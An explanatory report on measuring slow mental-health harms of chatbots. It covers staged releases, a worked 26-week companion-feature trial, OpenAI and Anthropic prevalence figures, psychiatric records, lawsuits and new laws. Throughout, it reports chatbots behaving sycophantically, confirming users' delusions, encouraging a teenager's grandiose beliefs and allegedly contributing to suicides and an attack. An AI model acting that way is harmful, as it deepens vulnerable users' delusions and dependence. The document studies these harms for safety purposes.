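Under the guideline, companies are not expected to measure side effects before approval if they occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. Those side effects, and any that take longer than a year to appear, have to be found after approval, through studies and reports from ordinary use. Companies could usually apply with six months of results. The European rules allowed them to submit the rest of the one-year data after approval, while the United States and Japan required it beforehand.

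Under the guideline, a company needs more patients or a longer study if there is reason to suspect late harm, for example because a related drug has caused it. Chatbots arguably qualify for that exception, given the reports about earlier models. A company also needs more evidence when a drug's benefit is small or when healthy people take it to prevent illness, since even a rare harm may outweigh the benefit.

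### Where the comparison with drugs fails

These patient numbers would be a poor standard for chatbots. Drug companies stop at around 1,500 patients largely because each one needs medical supervision and bears the risk of an unproven treatment. A large chatbot company could enrol a million people in a day, and it has more reason to, because a harm that affects 3 per cent of a billion users affects 30 million people. Chatbot companies would find it harder to meet the six-month requirement, which is several times longer than the review window.

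The guideline's timing also depends on regulators' decades of experience with earlier drugs, which allowed it to state that most side effects first appear within the first few months of treatment. No comparable record exists for chatbots, so a six-month rule for them would be a guess.

A drug trial controls the dose and can give the comparison group a placebo. Chatbot users decide for themselves how long to use the chatbot, and there is no convincing placebo for one. A new model is usually compared with the previous model, which is like testing a drug against another active treatment. According to the drug guideline, such a trial cannot show how often the problem would occur with neither.

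Finally, a drug stays the same after approval. If a study finds a dangerous side effect in the third year, doctors can use the finding to protect every later patient. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in January, March and April 2025, so it would have replaced the January version at least twice before a six-month study of that version ended. The results would help protect users of later models only to the extent that those models affect people in the same way.

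## What evidence can each stage of a staged release supply?

A company cannot finish a six-month study of a model before launch, but it can start one with the first users and use the results to decide who gets the model next. In a staged release, the model goes first to staff, then to volunteers, a small random sample of users, a growing share of users, and finally everyone except perhaps a holdout group. Developers publish little about how long each stage lasts. The documented stages took days or weeks, and the published results mostly concern the model's replies and users' preferences.

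| Stage | Size and length | What it can show | What it cannot show | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Employees; OpenAI has not said how many or for how long | Odd tone, obvious flattery, crude faults | Effects on lonely or unwell people | Whether outsiders may try it |
| Opt-in alpha | Nearly 200 partners for GPT-5.5; OpenAI set no size or length when it announced the stage in 2025 | Early hints of attachment, faults nobody had thought to test for | Whether the model caused them, since nobody serves as a comparison | What to measure next |
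| Small A/B test | "A small number" of ChatGPT users; online companies' tests usually last three days to three months | Differences in replies, ratings and use, and in people if testers question them | Rare harms, and any that begin after the test | Whether to expand, change or stop |
| Growing percentage | Two days for the April 2025 GPT-4o update, 14 days for Grok 4.1 | Rare faults that appear quickly | Slow harms, since most users have only just joined | Whether to pause the expansion |
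| General release with a holdout | 0.5% of users for over a decade in Facebook's advert holdout; no comparable chatbot example is on record here | Slow and fairly rare harms, compared with the old version | Harm that both versions cause | Whether to keep, change or withdraw the model |

### What developers have learned at each stage

OpenAI informally calls its staff tests "vibe checks". Experienced model designers spend time with each new model and judge whether it is helpful and respectful. Employees could try a model for longer than anyone else before launch, but they are a poor group for studying dependence, because many would use it mainly for work and few would want to tell their employer they had grown attached to it.

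Outside testers may reveal more. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those with early access to ChatGPT's advanced voice mode thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. These remarks could not establish that the voice caused attachment, but the feature prompted OpenAI's first study of users' emotional well-being, the four-week trial with MIT. OpenAI published the results in March 2025, ten months after it introduced voice mode. Testers can provide a hint within days, but checking it takes much longer than an alpha stage lasts.

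A randomised test can establish a cause, but only for the outcomes testers measure. In early A/B tests, OpenAI examined a random sample of replies and found much less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. The tests had the comparison groups needed to study harms that take weeks to appear, but OpenAI reported only on the replies, so readers can't tell whether users became less dependent on the chatbot. A company running such a test could also survey both groups a month later. Anderson and colleagues propose opt-in follow-ups of this kind, using established questionnaires on life satisfaction and well-being.

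Releasing a model to a growing share of users adds people faster than it adds weeks of use per person. xAI ran what it called a silent rollout of its chatbot model Grok 4.1 from 1 to 14 November 2025, sending a rising share of traffic to preliminary versions. In blind comparisons with the previous model's replies, the new model's replies won 64.78 per cent of the time. If the share of traffic rose steadily, the average user of the new model had been on it for only about a week by the end of the rollout.

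xAI (2025) also measured sycophancy for the model card, its public report on the model's safety. The Decoder reported that the score, where lower is better, rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before replying. Gizmodo gives 0.23 for the version that does not. People preferred a model that agreed with them more, but the figures don't establish that they preferred it for that reason, and xAI may have changed the model between the preliminary versions and the one it scored.

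OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how a company can lose its comparison group. Consumer accounts lost access to the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, as Willison noted that day. Paying users could soon choose GPT-4o again, but those who did differed from those who did not, so they could not serve as a holdout.

### A companion feature released over 26 weeks

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer an "adult mode" for sexually explicit conversations, initially planned for that December. In March 2026, OpenAI postponed it with no new date. The company told the Financial Times that it would first conduct "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments", according to The Next Web (2026). Studying what such a feature does to people over months requires some people to use it, but a staged release can limit how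 many do so before the first results arrive.

Suppose a company wants to add a companion with a warm personality and a memory of past conversations to its chatbot. The numbers in this example are invented. Staff have already tried the feature, and before anyone else does, the company writes down four things:

- **Groups.** In weeks 1 and 2, 2,000 volunteers try it. At the start of week 3, the company takes 20,000 adults who have asked for the feature and agreed to take part. Half of them, chosen at random, get it immediately. The others use the ordinary chatbot until the end of week 26. If the results at week 8 allow, the company then admits 1 million people at random from a waiting list of 2 million.
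- **Outcome scales.** Participants report loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, and any regret about acting on the chatbot's advice.
- **Follow-up dates.** The 20,000 answer before they start and in weeks 8, 16 and 26. The company also contacts those who have stopped using the chatbot.
- **Stopping rules.** The release continues only if the company can rule out an average rise in dependence of more than 0.15 standard deviations. Clinicians who don't know which group a person is in review every reported crisis, and a fixed excess among feature users pauses the release.

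Writing the rules down first matters because people can always find fault with an unwelcome result. Some OpenAI staff, for example, criticized the MIT trial as too small. If the company had agreed in advance on what trial size and what result would be enough, staff would have had that argument before anyone knew the outcome.

**At week 2**, the company would know about crude faults, whether volunteers liked the companion, and whether they had begun to treat it as a friend. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial decided within a week whether to do so. The company would not know whether the companion made anyone more dependent, because all the volunteers had it, with no comparison group. Their enthusiasm would not reliably predict how much they would like it later, since the appeal of warmth fades. These results could justify starting the randomised test, but not a wider release.

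**At week 8**, the first 10,000 people would have had the feature for six weeks, longer than participants in the trials on warmth and sycophancy. If 6,000 people in each group answered, the margin of error on an average difference would be about 0.036 standard deviations. The company could continue if the measured rise in dependence was below about 0.11 standard deviations. The company would also know whether people were seeing less of their friends.

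Serious crises would still be hard to interpret. Suppose the clinicians had confirmed 14 and were equally likely to hear about crises in either group. If the feature were harmless, 11 or more of the 14 would be among its users only about 3 per cent of the time, so a split of 11 to 3 could trigger a pause. A split of 9 to 5 or worse would happen by chance about one time in five, but a 9 to 5 split might also reflect a real rise of 80 per cent. On the earlier eight-week curve, only 41 per cent of eventual cases would have appeared by then.

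**At week 26**, the original group would have had 24 weeks of use, long enough for 88 per cent of cases to appear on the same curve. With 4,000 answers from each group, the company could still detect small changes in the averages. The million people admitted in week 9 would have had 18 weeks of use. The company could compare their conversations with those of the million still waiting and detect a 20 per cent rise in a warning sign that normally appears in 0.07 per cent of users.

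The company would still know nothing about use beyond six months, about teenagers, or about people who did not answer. It would also soon lose its comparison group, because it had promised those 10,000 people the feature. To follow them for a full year, the company would need them to agree at the start to wait longer.

### When the model changes during the study

The company would probably update the model at least twice before week 26. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it the previous May, or about one every ten weeks. It updated GPT-5's default model on 3 October 2025, eight weeks after launch.

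The model a user talks to can also change in less visible ways. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). But from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch a sensitive conversation to another model partway through, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. A person who reported using GPT-4o all autumn may have had their most emotional conversations with another model.

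Outside researchers also can't always go back and test the version in question. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the continually updated GPT-4o from its API in February 2026 and has not supplied a fixed copy of the later versions. The newest fixed copy dates from November 2024, so researchers can't use the API to replay conversations on the GPT-4o that people were using in mid-2025.

A company could freeze the model for the study's participants. It would then know which version had caused any effect, but by the end of the study nobody else would be using that version, and the company would have withheld safety fixes from participants. Alternatively, it could give both groups every update and test the companion feature as it changes. The company could not tell from the result which update had done harm, but the result would help it decide whether to keep offering the feature.

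Some findings should outlast a version, such as which questionnaires detect dependence, who is most at risk and roughly when the harm appears. The rate of harm is much less likely to carry over. To rely on an old follow-up for a new version, a company would have to show that:

- the new version scores about the same on traits linked to the harm, such as warmth and sycophancy;
- the link between those traits and the harm has held through at least one earlier update, with a follow-up of users to confirm the prediction;
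- memory, system prompts and the rules for switching between models work in much the same way;
- the same kinds of people use it, for similar purposes.

The first condition is the easiest to check. Anderson and colleagues want providers to rerun the same well-being evaluations after each major update and publish any drift. The company should compare the new version with the one whose users it followed, because small changes add up. On the warmth scale used by Kirk and colleagues, five updates that each added 0.1 would take a model from 0 to 0.5, the level at which attachment peaked, even though each version would seem much like the last.

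Findings of harm from an old version should carry over to a new one more readily than findings of no harm. If the old version made people dependent and the new one is just as warm, the company has reason to expect the same harm. Finding no harm in the old version is less reassuring, because the update may have introduced a new fault.

### Withdrawing a model that people depend on

Staged release limits harm partly because a company can reverse a bad decision, as OpenAI did within days in April 2025. Reversal is harder after several months, because people can become dependent during the weeks a company needs to detect dependence.

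GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o without notice on 7 August 2025, after GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days. The next day Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to restore it for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back for all paying users, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal, in posts that Willison reproduced. In another post, quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He called suddenly removing models that people depended on in their work a mistake.

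Many of the complaints were about companionship rather than work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for tasks. One person whose chatbot was called Hugh wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." Another said that a companion named Rui was no longer Rui on a different model. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reported crying all morning.

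For the final retirement, OpenAI instead gave users 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that newer models now let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. By then, 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The share was low partly because Altman had restored the model only for paying users. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 per cent could still be several hundred thousand people.

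Users protested despite the notice. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and activity was highest around the February retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. Altman said on a podcast in February that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" (Fortune, 2026).

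The posts show that some people were distressed, but not how many, how badly or for how long. Everyone using the hashtag was taking part in a campaign. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and Lai warns that people may heighten their grief for a public audience. Neither study measured anyone's health before and after the withdrawal.

Users' distress at losing a model is a reason to plan its withdrawal carefully, but a poor reason to keep a harmful model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that attachment is a safety concern in its own right, because attached users may campaign against removing the model. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. If it was right, some of the people protesting the switch were those it was meant to protect.

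Lai recommends "end-of-life" pathways, such as archives of past conversations, optional access to the old model, and ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. It is unclear which of these would help, and carrying a relationship over might prolong the dependence. A company retiring a model could test whether longer notice helps by randomly giving some users two weeks' notice and others two months, then asking both groups how they were coping.

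The company in the 26-week example should decide how it would withdraw the feature before the first volunteer starts. If the companion encouraged self-harm, the company would have to stop that immediately, even if doing so distressed users. If dependence rose gradually, it could close the feature to new users first, then give existing users notice and a chance to say goodbye, and check on them a month later. Capping the feature at 10,000 people until week 8 would also leave fewer people to wean off it.

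### Stating the follow-up period behind a safety claim

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026), Li, Jiang and Liu proposed a rule for what companies claim rather than when they release. They object to a company concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because it found no unacceptable replies in a sample.

Under the proposal, providers would state which outputs and patterns of interaction their safety evidence covers, which people and configuration they tested, and how long they followed those people. A product meant for regular personal advice or companionship would need evidence about sustained use, in proportion to its role. The researchers don't ask for proof that there are no long-term harms.

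The company in the example could then claim that, among adults who asked for the feature and used it with memory switched on for 24 weeks, dependence did not rise by more than 0.15 standard deviations on average. It would have to add that 40 per cent of them answered the last questionnaire, that it updated the model during the study, and that it did not test anyone under 18. OpenAI measured a fall in sycophancy in GPT-5, and would have to add that it sampled replies and did not follow users over time.

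This is a position paper, and nobody has tested whether such statements would change what companies do. A provider could report a follow-up of zero weeks and release the model anyway. The rule might also miss general chatbots if it depended on how companies describe their products. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year earlier. The evidence should therefore match what people do with a chatbot, even if its maker sells it as an office tool.

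### Objections to testing people for months

Waiting for evidence keeps a useful product from people it would help, and some studies have found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term. Delay can also cause harm. If OpenAI had held GPT-5 back for 26 weeks, most people would have spent those weeks using the more sycophantic GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues argue that the evidence required should scale with the claim and with how plausible the harm is. A tool for one isolated task needs far less evidence than a persistent personal adviser, and a company can introduce reversible safeguards while it gathers stronger evidence. The requirement should also depend on whether a change is likely to lower or raise the risk. A company could quickly release an update that reduces sycophancy and follow its users afterwards, but wait for results before adding warmth or memory. Waiting would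 deprive some people of a real benefit for half a year, including people who are lonely now and want the companion.

Surveys are a smaller burden on a company than losing time to competitors. At an invented price of $5 for each completed questionnaire, four rounds with 20,000 people would cost at most $400,000. That is little for a company with hundreds of millions of users but a serious expense for a start-up, which might have only 20,000 users in total. A company that tests for six months when its competitors don't will bear the whole delay itself.

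People in an A/B test often don't know that they are in one, and xAI called its rollout silent. Companies can reply that a full release also exposes people to an unproven model without their knowledge, and that nobody learns from it because there is no comparison group. That is a fair defence of comparing two versions that the company believes to be safe, but a much weaker one when the company suspects that one version causes dependence and releases it to find out. People in such a test should know what the company is testing, agree to it, and be able to leave without losing their accounts.

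A waiting list makes this easier, because everyone in the example has asked for the feature and nobody receives it unknowingly. Somebody other than the product team should apply the stopping rules, since that team gains from carrying on. The people waiting need protection too, so if the new version proves clearly safer, the company should end the comparison and give it to them.

Following people for months also means collecting sensitive information about them. Li and colleagues warn against using safety to justify unlimited surveillance, and ask for consent, minimal data and limited storage. Anderson and colleagues also argue for voluntary, privacy-preserving follow-ups. They concede that such measurements are difficult, but point out that companies already optimise for engagement, which can affect people's lives for years without being audited.

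Requiring consent makes the previous objection easier to answer, but a representative group harder to recruit. As in the year-long surveys, the most vulnerable people may never join or may stop replying. It helps to choose participants who have asked for a companion chatbot, because they resemble its eventual users more than a paid survey panel does. The company can also invite additional heavy users, and count crises among everyone it assigned, including those who never return a questionnaire.

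Recruiting people with a history of psychosis would provide the most relevant evidence but also put them at the greatest risk. Drug companies face the same problem and often leave such patients out of early trials. Doctors can then decline to prescribe the drug to them, but anyone with an account can use a general chatbot. A chatbot company that has excluded vulnerable people from its study can disclose this, as Li and colleagues propose, but unless it can recognise them among its users, they will be using the feature from the first day of general release.

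## What can be learned after general release, and who can see it?

After general release, a company no longer has to recruit vulnerable people to learn how a model affects them, because they are already among its users. But the company sees only what they type. A psychiatrist who treats one of them can examine the person directly but may never learn what the chatbot wrote. Most evidence gathered after release comes from one of these two sources, and very little of it follows the same person for long.

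### What OpenAI counts

The most widely used company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI defined each kind of worrying conversation in detail, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and used a detection system to flag such conversations in ordinary use. The last column below assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

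| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. Of the two suicide figures, the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking, while the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent.

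ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October percentages still held, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. Researchers still rely on those percentages. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) compared its hospital data with them a year later. Newer percentages might not reveal a trend, because OpenAI warned that it would keep changing its definitions and methods and that later figures might not be comparable.

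### What Anthropic found in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader kind of harm. They call a person "situationally disempowered" if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the team mainly rated each conversation for its potential to have one of these effects.

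Researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. A more capable one rated the rest for problems such as distorting reality, on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating for distorting reality meant, for example, that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) received that rating. In about one in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

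The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three effects. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for people who ask Claude for relationship advice.

The team also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users had apparently adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018 per cent, users had taken an action that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because users who regret a message have no particular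 reason to go back and tell the chatbot. Most users who adopted a false belief still held it, so they did not express regret.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual harm also became more common that summer but declined towards the end of the period.

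The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it took place over several months, whereas a change caused only by the models should have appeared soon after people began using them. Conversations on high-risk topics became more common, which explains part of the rise, but the rates also increased within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

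The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 950 of 1,000 ratings are about ordinary faults, such as broken code, and 50 are from people in personal trouble. If a better model leads to 500 fewer ratings about faults, the share from people in trouble doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, although there are still 50 of them. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

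Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation, as the experiments on sycophantic advice would suggest.

### Why these rates do not show cause

OpenAI acknowledges that its detector has to flag some people who are well in order to catch a useful share of real cases, and its post gives no error rates. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate of how common it is. Suppose 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.03 per cent of everyone else would flag 400 real cases and 300 false ones, or 0.07 per cent of users. If only 100 of every million showed signs, a detector also catching 80 per cent of them but wrongly flagging 0.062 per cent of everyone else would flag the same share of users.

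More than 95 per cent of Anthropic's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the model rates a mild case as moderate, the rating passes, but the error adds the case to the trend.

A weekly percentage also doesn't show how long people have been in trouble. If 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis each week, the yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.07 per cent, if they are the same people every week, to about 3.6 per cent, if they are completely different people every week. The weekly estimate can't narrow that range. Anthropic's study is more limited still because it counts conversations, so the team could not tell whether two worrying conversations in the same week came from one person or two.

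Even a perfect count would include people who would have been ill anyway, and someone who is awake all night with racing thoughts may be more likely than usual to open ChatGPT. The count may also include people the chatbot helped. A person who describes a plan for suicide is part of the 0.15 per cent whether the chatbot persuaded them to call a crisis line or encouraged the plan.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic produced these figures by comparing randomly assigned groups, for example by using a holdout. The counts are still useful for deciding how large such a comparison has to be and for noticing a sudden jump after an update.

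### What psychiatric records contain

Hospitals can see whether a person received a diagnosis, which companies can't. A Danish team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Futurism reports that 181 notes mentioned chatbots. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the team judged that chatbot use had apparently harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Some other patients seemed to benefit, for instance by understanding their symptoms better or feeling less lonely.

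Bergson and colleagues did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They started with 215,712 people who had received mental-health care between December 2022 and April 2026, and kept those with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. Reading the notes left them with 73 patients. In 28 of them, using a chatbot had apparently made the psychosis worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes.

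Of the 28 users whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. This would fit the idea that a chatbot can strengthen a suspicion before it becomes a fixed belief. However, doctors usually take a fuller history from someone who is psychotic for the first time, so they may have been more likely to ask these patients about chatbots.

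The records also suggest that few of these patients had been entirely well. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication. The researchers classed the chatbot as an amplifier of symptoms in 18 cases and as a catalyst that brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

Bergson and colleagues calculate that 0.013 per cent of mental-health patients were affected, and write that this "converges with" OpenAI's estimates of 0.07 per cent of weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages. The resemblance is accidental, because their percentage is of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are of users in one week and of individual messages. The Danish figure of 38 in 54,000 is also 0.07 per cent, but that match is accidental too.

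Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model's sycophancy may have contributed, but over the same period chatbots also gained many more users and doctors heard more about the problem. The Danish team also found a clear increase over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes.

Both studies miss people who never see a psychiatrist and patients whom nobody asked about chatbots. Østergaard thinks the recorded cases are "the tip of the iceberg". *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, notes that some patients mention the chatbot but not what they told it. Without seeing the conversation, a doctor can't easily judge whether the chatbot fed a delusion or was merely part of its content. The Vanderbilt results came out nearly eight months after GPT-4o was removed from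 ChatGPT, too late to inform any decision about that model.

### Case reports, support groups and lawsuits

A case report can include the conversation as well as the diagnosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week without sleep. She was confused, heard the voices of ancestors and politicians, and had delusions of grandeur. When her parents took away her phone, they found thousands of messages with a chatbot. It had told her that a boy returned her feelings and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. The log began three months before the visit.

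One girl had a psychiatric emergency three months after her chat log began. This is one of the few such intervals documented, but the chatbot was only one of many possible causes. She had a history of anxiety and depression, a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral infection, and she regularly drank highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her doctors later diagnosed bipolar disorder.

The Human Line Project, the support organisation whose count of almost 300 cases appeared at the start, has continued to grow. It had helped 357 people since March 2025 when The Logic reported on it in 2026, and *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, in The Hustle, says its support group has about 400 vetted members. These numbers include only people who recognised that something had gone wrong, found the organisation and asked for help. They would rise if more people were harmed or if more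 people heard of the project.

Counts based on press coverage have a similar weakness. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes one Chinese-language newspaper article as reporting an actual incident, on the grounds that chatbots had contributed directly to delusions and hospital admissions. That classification depends on the article's claims, and nobody at the monitor examined a patient. Press counts can also include many articles about one dramatic case, and they miss cases that no journalist hears of.

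Lawsuits can bring out evidence that no other source has, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. Moore and colleagues note that two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The Logic reports that the mother of a victim of the February 2026 Tumbler Ridge shootings filed a later suit in British Columbia, claiming that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan. The victim of such a harm may never have used the chatbot, so a survey of users would not record it.

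Two earlier cases involve teenagers who died by suicide. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, sued Character.AI in October 2024, about 18 months after he began using the service. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, about 11 months after he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle the Setzer case. A settlement does not decide whether the chatbot caused the death, and the evidence may never become public.

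| Source | What it counts | Who is missing | When the signal arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric records | Patients whose notes link a chatbot to worse illness | People outside psychiatric care, and patients nobody asked | Nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch at Vanderbilt; dates of first use not given |
| Case reports | One patient in detail | Everyone else, so there is no rate | Three months after the log began, in Aquilina's case; published later |
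| Human Line Project | People who seek its help | People who don't think they were harmed or don't know the project | Counting began more than two years after ChatGPT's launch |
| Press-based monitor | Published articles | Cases that journalists don't cover | After a journalist learns of the case |
| Lawsuits | People with a lawyer and enough evidence | People who can't sue or prefer not to | 11 and 18 months after first use, in the two teenagers' cases |

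### What the law requires companies to monitor

Several governments now require companies to watch for some of these harms, mostly by detecting a crisis or reporting a serious incident.

| Rule | In force since | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most advanced general models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay |
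| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Detect and respond to signs of suicidal thinking; remind users that they are not talking to a human |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026; annual reports from July 2027 | Maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm; later, report the number of crisis referrals |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Manage the emotional risks of services that imitate human interaction |

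The EU Act counts a death or serious harm to someone's health as a serious incident. The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting these incidents. A company that signs it has to report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to mental or physical health within 15 days. For a slow harm, the company may not learn of its model's involvement until months after the person was hurt, or may never learn of it.

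The code also asks signatories to monitor models after release, through methods such as user feedback, reporting channels and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. This monitoring concerns systemic risks, so it would cover emotional dependence only if a company had identified it as a systemic risk. The code doesn't require a company to contact the same users again after a month or a year.

As enacted in October 2025, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. The office will publish the data. Operators must report how many times they referred users to a crisis service, without identifying anyone. A higher number could mean that more users were in danger, that the same users were referred repeatedly, or that the operator had improved its detector. Operators do not have to report delusions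 or dependence. The law also lets anyone injured by a violation sue the operator.

New York's law has no public reporting requirement. It also leaves out systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, which may exclude the kind of use that often comes before a delusion. More than half of nine people interviewed about their delusional spirals had first used the chatbot for productivity and practical work, according to Tech Policy Press. California's definition is broader because it depends partly on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs.

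China's approach comes closest to following a person over time. In December 2025, its internet regulator published a draft that called on providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotion or addiction. A provider can't judge dependence from one message, so it would have to look at repeated use. But these assessments were meant to guide intervention with individuals, and the draft did not call on providers to follow a defined group of users and publish how many became dependent, or how soon.

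American officials have asked chatbot companies for information without creating a continuing duty to provide it. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Moore and colleagues report that 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". A company could answer either request with data it already had.

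None of these measures requires a company to follow the same users over time and report what happened to them. A company could comply with every measure and still not know whether people who have used its chatbot for six months are worse off than people who have used it for one month.

### Who could see more?

Companies already hold much of the data such a study would need. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 viewpoint article, describes users who drift over days or weeks towards a delusion or a suicidal crisis. Before the crisis, they may use the chatbot compulsively, lose sleep and withdraw from other people, even if nothing in the conversation is overtly unsafe. A detector that looks for alarming messages would miss this stage, but the times of the messages might reveal it. The girl in Aquilina's report later said she would stay up at night talking to the chatbot for five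 hours. Her parents learned this from the log after she became ill, but the company could have seen it at the time.

A company could use such records to group users by the month they joined and publish, for each week of use, the share who showed a given warning sign for the first time. It could do this without releasing any conversations. The figures would give an estimate of how long the harm takes to appear, which trials and chat logs have not provided. Repeating the calculation for each model would also show whether the pattern had changed, if the company kept its detector the same.

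The calculation requires the company to link each person's conversations over months, which Anthropic's method avoids to protect privacy. It would also create a list of users the company suspected of being psychotic. In the invented example above, 300 of every 700 people on that list would be there by mistake. Published totals would not identify anyone on the list, but it might leak, or a court or government might demand it. Users also open second accounts and switch between chatbots, so the date they joined one service isn't always when they started using AI.

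Outside researchers, by contrast, have published methods but very little data. Sharma and colleagues released their classification instructions so that other companies could measure the same patterns, and Moore and colleagues released their tool for labelling chat logs. Anyone can use these on conversations they have permission to read. For now, those are mostly donated logs. The Logic reports that 12 of the 19 logs Moore and colleagues studied came through the Human Line Project.

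Donated chat histories give researchers a person's whole record, with consent, but so far the donors are mainly people who were harmed. The most useful addition would be people who used the same chatbot as heavily and stayed well, a comparison group that Moore and colleagues lacked. People who feel fine have less reason to hand over a year of private messages, so researchers would probably have to pay them.

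Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to build datasets that combine long conversation histories with questionnaires about the user. They warn that people may write differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations, and that those who agree to take part will not be typical. A company could avoid the first problem by having a model estimate a person's questionnaire score from messages they had already written, but Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates weak approximations unless researchers validate them properly.

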